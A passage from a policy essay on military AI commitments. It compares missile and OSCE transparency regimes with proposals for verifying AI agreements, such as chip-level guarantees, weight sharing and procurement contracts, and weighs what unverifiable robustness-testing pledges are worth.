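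In 2005 only about a third of subscribing states submitted their declarations. *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022) reports that the share rose to more than two-thirds within a few years, and credits an easier website and a "nil form" for states with no missiles to declare. It calls the rate among states with missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory" and says launch notifications have become general practice. NTI records that the United States reportedly agreed only in May 2010 to notify most of its launches.

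The system also survived the invasion of Ukraine. Brockmann and Héau's *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* reports that the 2022 annual meeting broke up early in an argument over whether to mention the war, but notifications continued. The HCoC Project Team's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code* shows that the states were still holding annual meetings in 2026.

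Brockmann and Héau point out that the submission rates are not public, so outsiders have to trust insiders. Maitre and Meyzonnade wrote their account for a project that the European Union funds to support the Code. A state can send every notification on time and still build any missiles it wants, and the Code's effect on missiles themselves is hard to determine. The number of states with ballistic missiles fell from 34 in 2002 to at least 27 in 2022, but the number of types in service rose significantly.

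The Vienna Document goes further. It is a political commitment among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and it requires them to exchange data on their forces every year and to announce major exercises. They must also accept up to three inspections a year, although the OSCE notes that some sensitive areas are off limits. Because these duties have dates and recipients, outsiders can say exactly who has failed to perform them:

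- **Uzbekistan** last submitted its military data in 2003, according to the US State Department (2025). In April 2024 it also hosted an exercise with India without notifying the other states of any major activity that year.
- **Kyrgyzstan** has sent nothing since 2014. Press releases from the military alliance it belongs to revealed three exercises on its territory in September 2024 that it had not announced.
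- **Armenia** last supplied its data in December 2019. It has since reported a "delay" of unspecified length every year, citing its conflict with Azerbaijan.
- **Russia** has withheld its data since its submission of December 2021.

Rosa Hernández reports that by February 2023, 50 of the 57 states had complied by supplying that year's information, and four, including Armenia, had given notice of a delay. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years, and Russia had refused to supply the information.

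Nobody could draw up such a list for paragraph J. Knowing which states are behind also lets other governments respond. The State Department says that it offered help to Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, and that Turkmenistan submitted its reports for 2024 and accepted every inspection.

But the Vienna Document did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine, even though everyone could see Russia's breach. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's emergency procedure to ask about the Russian forces on its border, and Russia did not take part. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) dates Russia's permanent withdrawal from implementation to March 2022.

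In a June 2025 statement published by the OSCE (2025), Russia defended itself by arguing that any data it sent would end up with states that were not complying themselves. The charge had some basis, because several governments had stopped applying the document towards Russia after the invasion, but Russia had caused the situation it complained about.

Miotto proposes borrowing from this model for military AI. States could exchange information on AI budgets, doctrines and research, and report incidents through existing contact points. They could also demonstrate new AI-equipped vehicles to foreign visitors without showing them the code. OSCE states set a precedent for software between 2013 and 2016, when they adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, including the reporting of vulnerabilities.

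Most of these acts would be visible, and they might well prevent a misunderstanding over a stray drone. They would reveal little about robustness, because a host can choose a sunny day and an empty road for its demonstration. Letting visitors bring their own netting would be a real test, but few hosts would agree to that.

### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Most recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns a different problem, which is how governments could check compliance with rules on training and running very large models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) places less confidence in inspections alone. Nuclear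 inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but visitors to a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from forbidden ones. The paper instead favours controls inside the chips, which it estimates will take several years to develop and deploy.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes such a control. Each AI chip would carry a second processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that could produce trustworthy reports of what the chip had done. Inspectors would take apart a random sample to check that nobody had altered the design. If they sampled one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices. By the same formula, the chance for 100 altered devices, enough for a fair-sized drone unit, is only about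 10%.

Aarne and Petrie include military equipment among the possible uses of their scheme, but they aim it at the most powerful chips and accept that it would miss small amounts of computing power. The modest processor in a cheap drone is the kind of hardware it would miss. A guaranteed chip could prove that the drone was running the version testers had approved, which would solve the problem of updates, but it could not prove that the approved version resists netting.

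*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI, covering the chips, the rest of the data centre and the staff. The measures for staff, which include whistleblower programmes, would transfer best to weapons. An engineer on a test range knows whether the ministry skipped the deception trials, even if the results are secret. But the engineer would need a legal way to report it, and laws on military secrets usually make reporting dangerous.

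Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* summarises Fujimoto and Benz's ideas about military AI. States would agree to share model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code, training data and logs, with protections so that nobody had to hand over everything. They would also monitor how much computing power each side used for military AI.

An observer could use computing power to estimate a project's size, but not to judge whether its product is easy to fool. Sharing weights with a rival would make a system less robust, because it would allow the full-knowledge attacks that got past several defences in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Close allies could share weights safely, but enemies would need a neutral system that ran the tests and released only a pass or a fail, and even that would leak a little information each time.

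A brief on Africa by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah, summarised in The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026), offers the proposal that best fits weapons already in use. Buyers' contracts would require suppliers to declare what a weapon does autonomously, give access to test evidence, and report incidents and material changes. The contracts would also require testing at delivery and after updates, and would let the buyer suspend or end the contract if a supplier's claims failed. Regional assessors would examine sensitive systems under controlled access, so that each country would not need its own laboratory.

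This would avoid several of the obstacles. The assessors could attack the actual weapon instead of reading about it, and the results could stay secret. A contract is also legally binding even when the political text behind it is not. The market is already substantial. A 2025 study counted 167 drone systems with autonomous features that the African Union and 19 African countries had acquired between 2000 and 2024.

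The scheme depends on bargaining power. A country with only one willing supplier cannot demand much, which is why Gor and Yeboah want African states to set common conditions. The scheme also doesn't cover weapons that a state builds for itself, so it would leave out the armed forces with the most advanced military AI.

### What an unverifiable commitment is worth

Supporters of the texts do not claim that anyone can enforce them. Depp called the Declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus but accepted that it was neither a treaty nor a detailed framework. RSIS argued that, with no binding agreement in prospect, managing the risks may depend on whether processes like REAIM can entrench norms that deter bad behaviour. There is some evidence that repeated drafting improves the standard. The first REAIM text did not mention enemy interference with AI, while the third names the manipulation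 of data, models and outputs.

Endorsement may also change routines. Steene and Jenks write that paragraph A entails work inside defence organisations, not just a political gesture. An official who has to brief foreign colleagues on testing will presumably first find out what testing is done. The best evidence for this effect comes from outside AI, in the Hague Code, where the share of states submitting declarations doubled without any threat of punishment, largely because the paperwork became easier.

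Less experienced armed forces could gain the most. Horowitz and Kahn say that militaries now want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that many are deploying it under haphazard policies with no chance to learn from one another. REAIM already encouraged states to exchange lessons in its Call to Action. A small army that learns from an ally how to run a deception trial benefits whether or not anyone verifies that it runs one.

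The best argument for unverified commitments on robustness is that an army mostly harms itself if it secretly skips testing whether its AI can be deceived. Arms control needs inspectors because a state that secretly keeps a banned missile gains from cheating. Checking therefore adds less to a robustness commitment than it would to a ban.

The argument works for the missed tank but much less well for the bus. When a drone hits a bus, the passengers suffer most of the harm, while a safeguard that sometimes breaks off a good attack burdens the army. Detecting a wrong target and calling off the strike mainly protect people outside the armed forces, so self-interest gives the least assurance that an army will provide these safeguards. Officials' interests can also differ from the army's. An official whose career depends on fast deployment may have moved to another job by the time an enemy finds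 the weakness.

Sceptics say that governments give up little by making such commitments. Mahmoud Javadi and Michal Onderco, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, saw both the Declaration and REAIM mainly as exercises in building coalitions, neither of them able to establish global rules. If that is right, endorsement shows whose side a government is on but not how it tests its weapons, because a careless ministry gives up no more by endorsing than a careful one does. If nine out of ten careful states would endorse a text, and nine out of ten careless ones would too, an observer cannot tell from a state's endorsement which kind it is.

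Refusals are some evidence against this view, since a government has no need to refuse a text that places no burden on it. But none of the reported objections concerned a clause on safeguards, which suggests that governments did not expect those clauses to burden them much.

States can also abandon the commitments easily. The United States let the Declaration's meetings lapse without an announcement, and no endorsing state seems to have protested publicly. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* notes that Google and Meta also quietly removed long-standing commitments not to use their AI for weapons or surveillance. Those pledges were at least specific enough for outsiders to notice their removal, whereas outsiders would see no change if a ministry stopped testing whether its own drones could be deceived.

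A buyer may also wrongly take a supplier country's endorsement as a sign that its weapons are well tested, and ask fewer questions. The Future Society argues that commitments and published safeguards cannot support decisions about buying or deploying a weapon unless independent assessors can test the claims.

On this evidence, unverified commitments help ministries that already want to do the work but have little effect on the others. To improve on that, endorsing states could agree on a one-page annual form. This would not need a new text, because the Declaration already commits them to release appropriate information. Each state could report whether its ministry requires tests against deliberate deception, whether it repeats them after updates, and which office signs off the results. States with no AI-enabled weapons could file a nil return. A government could lie on the form, but a national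 auditor or a parliamentary committee with access to the files could show that a "yes" was false, which is very hard to do with a claim that the safeguards were appropriate.
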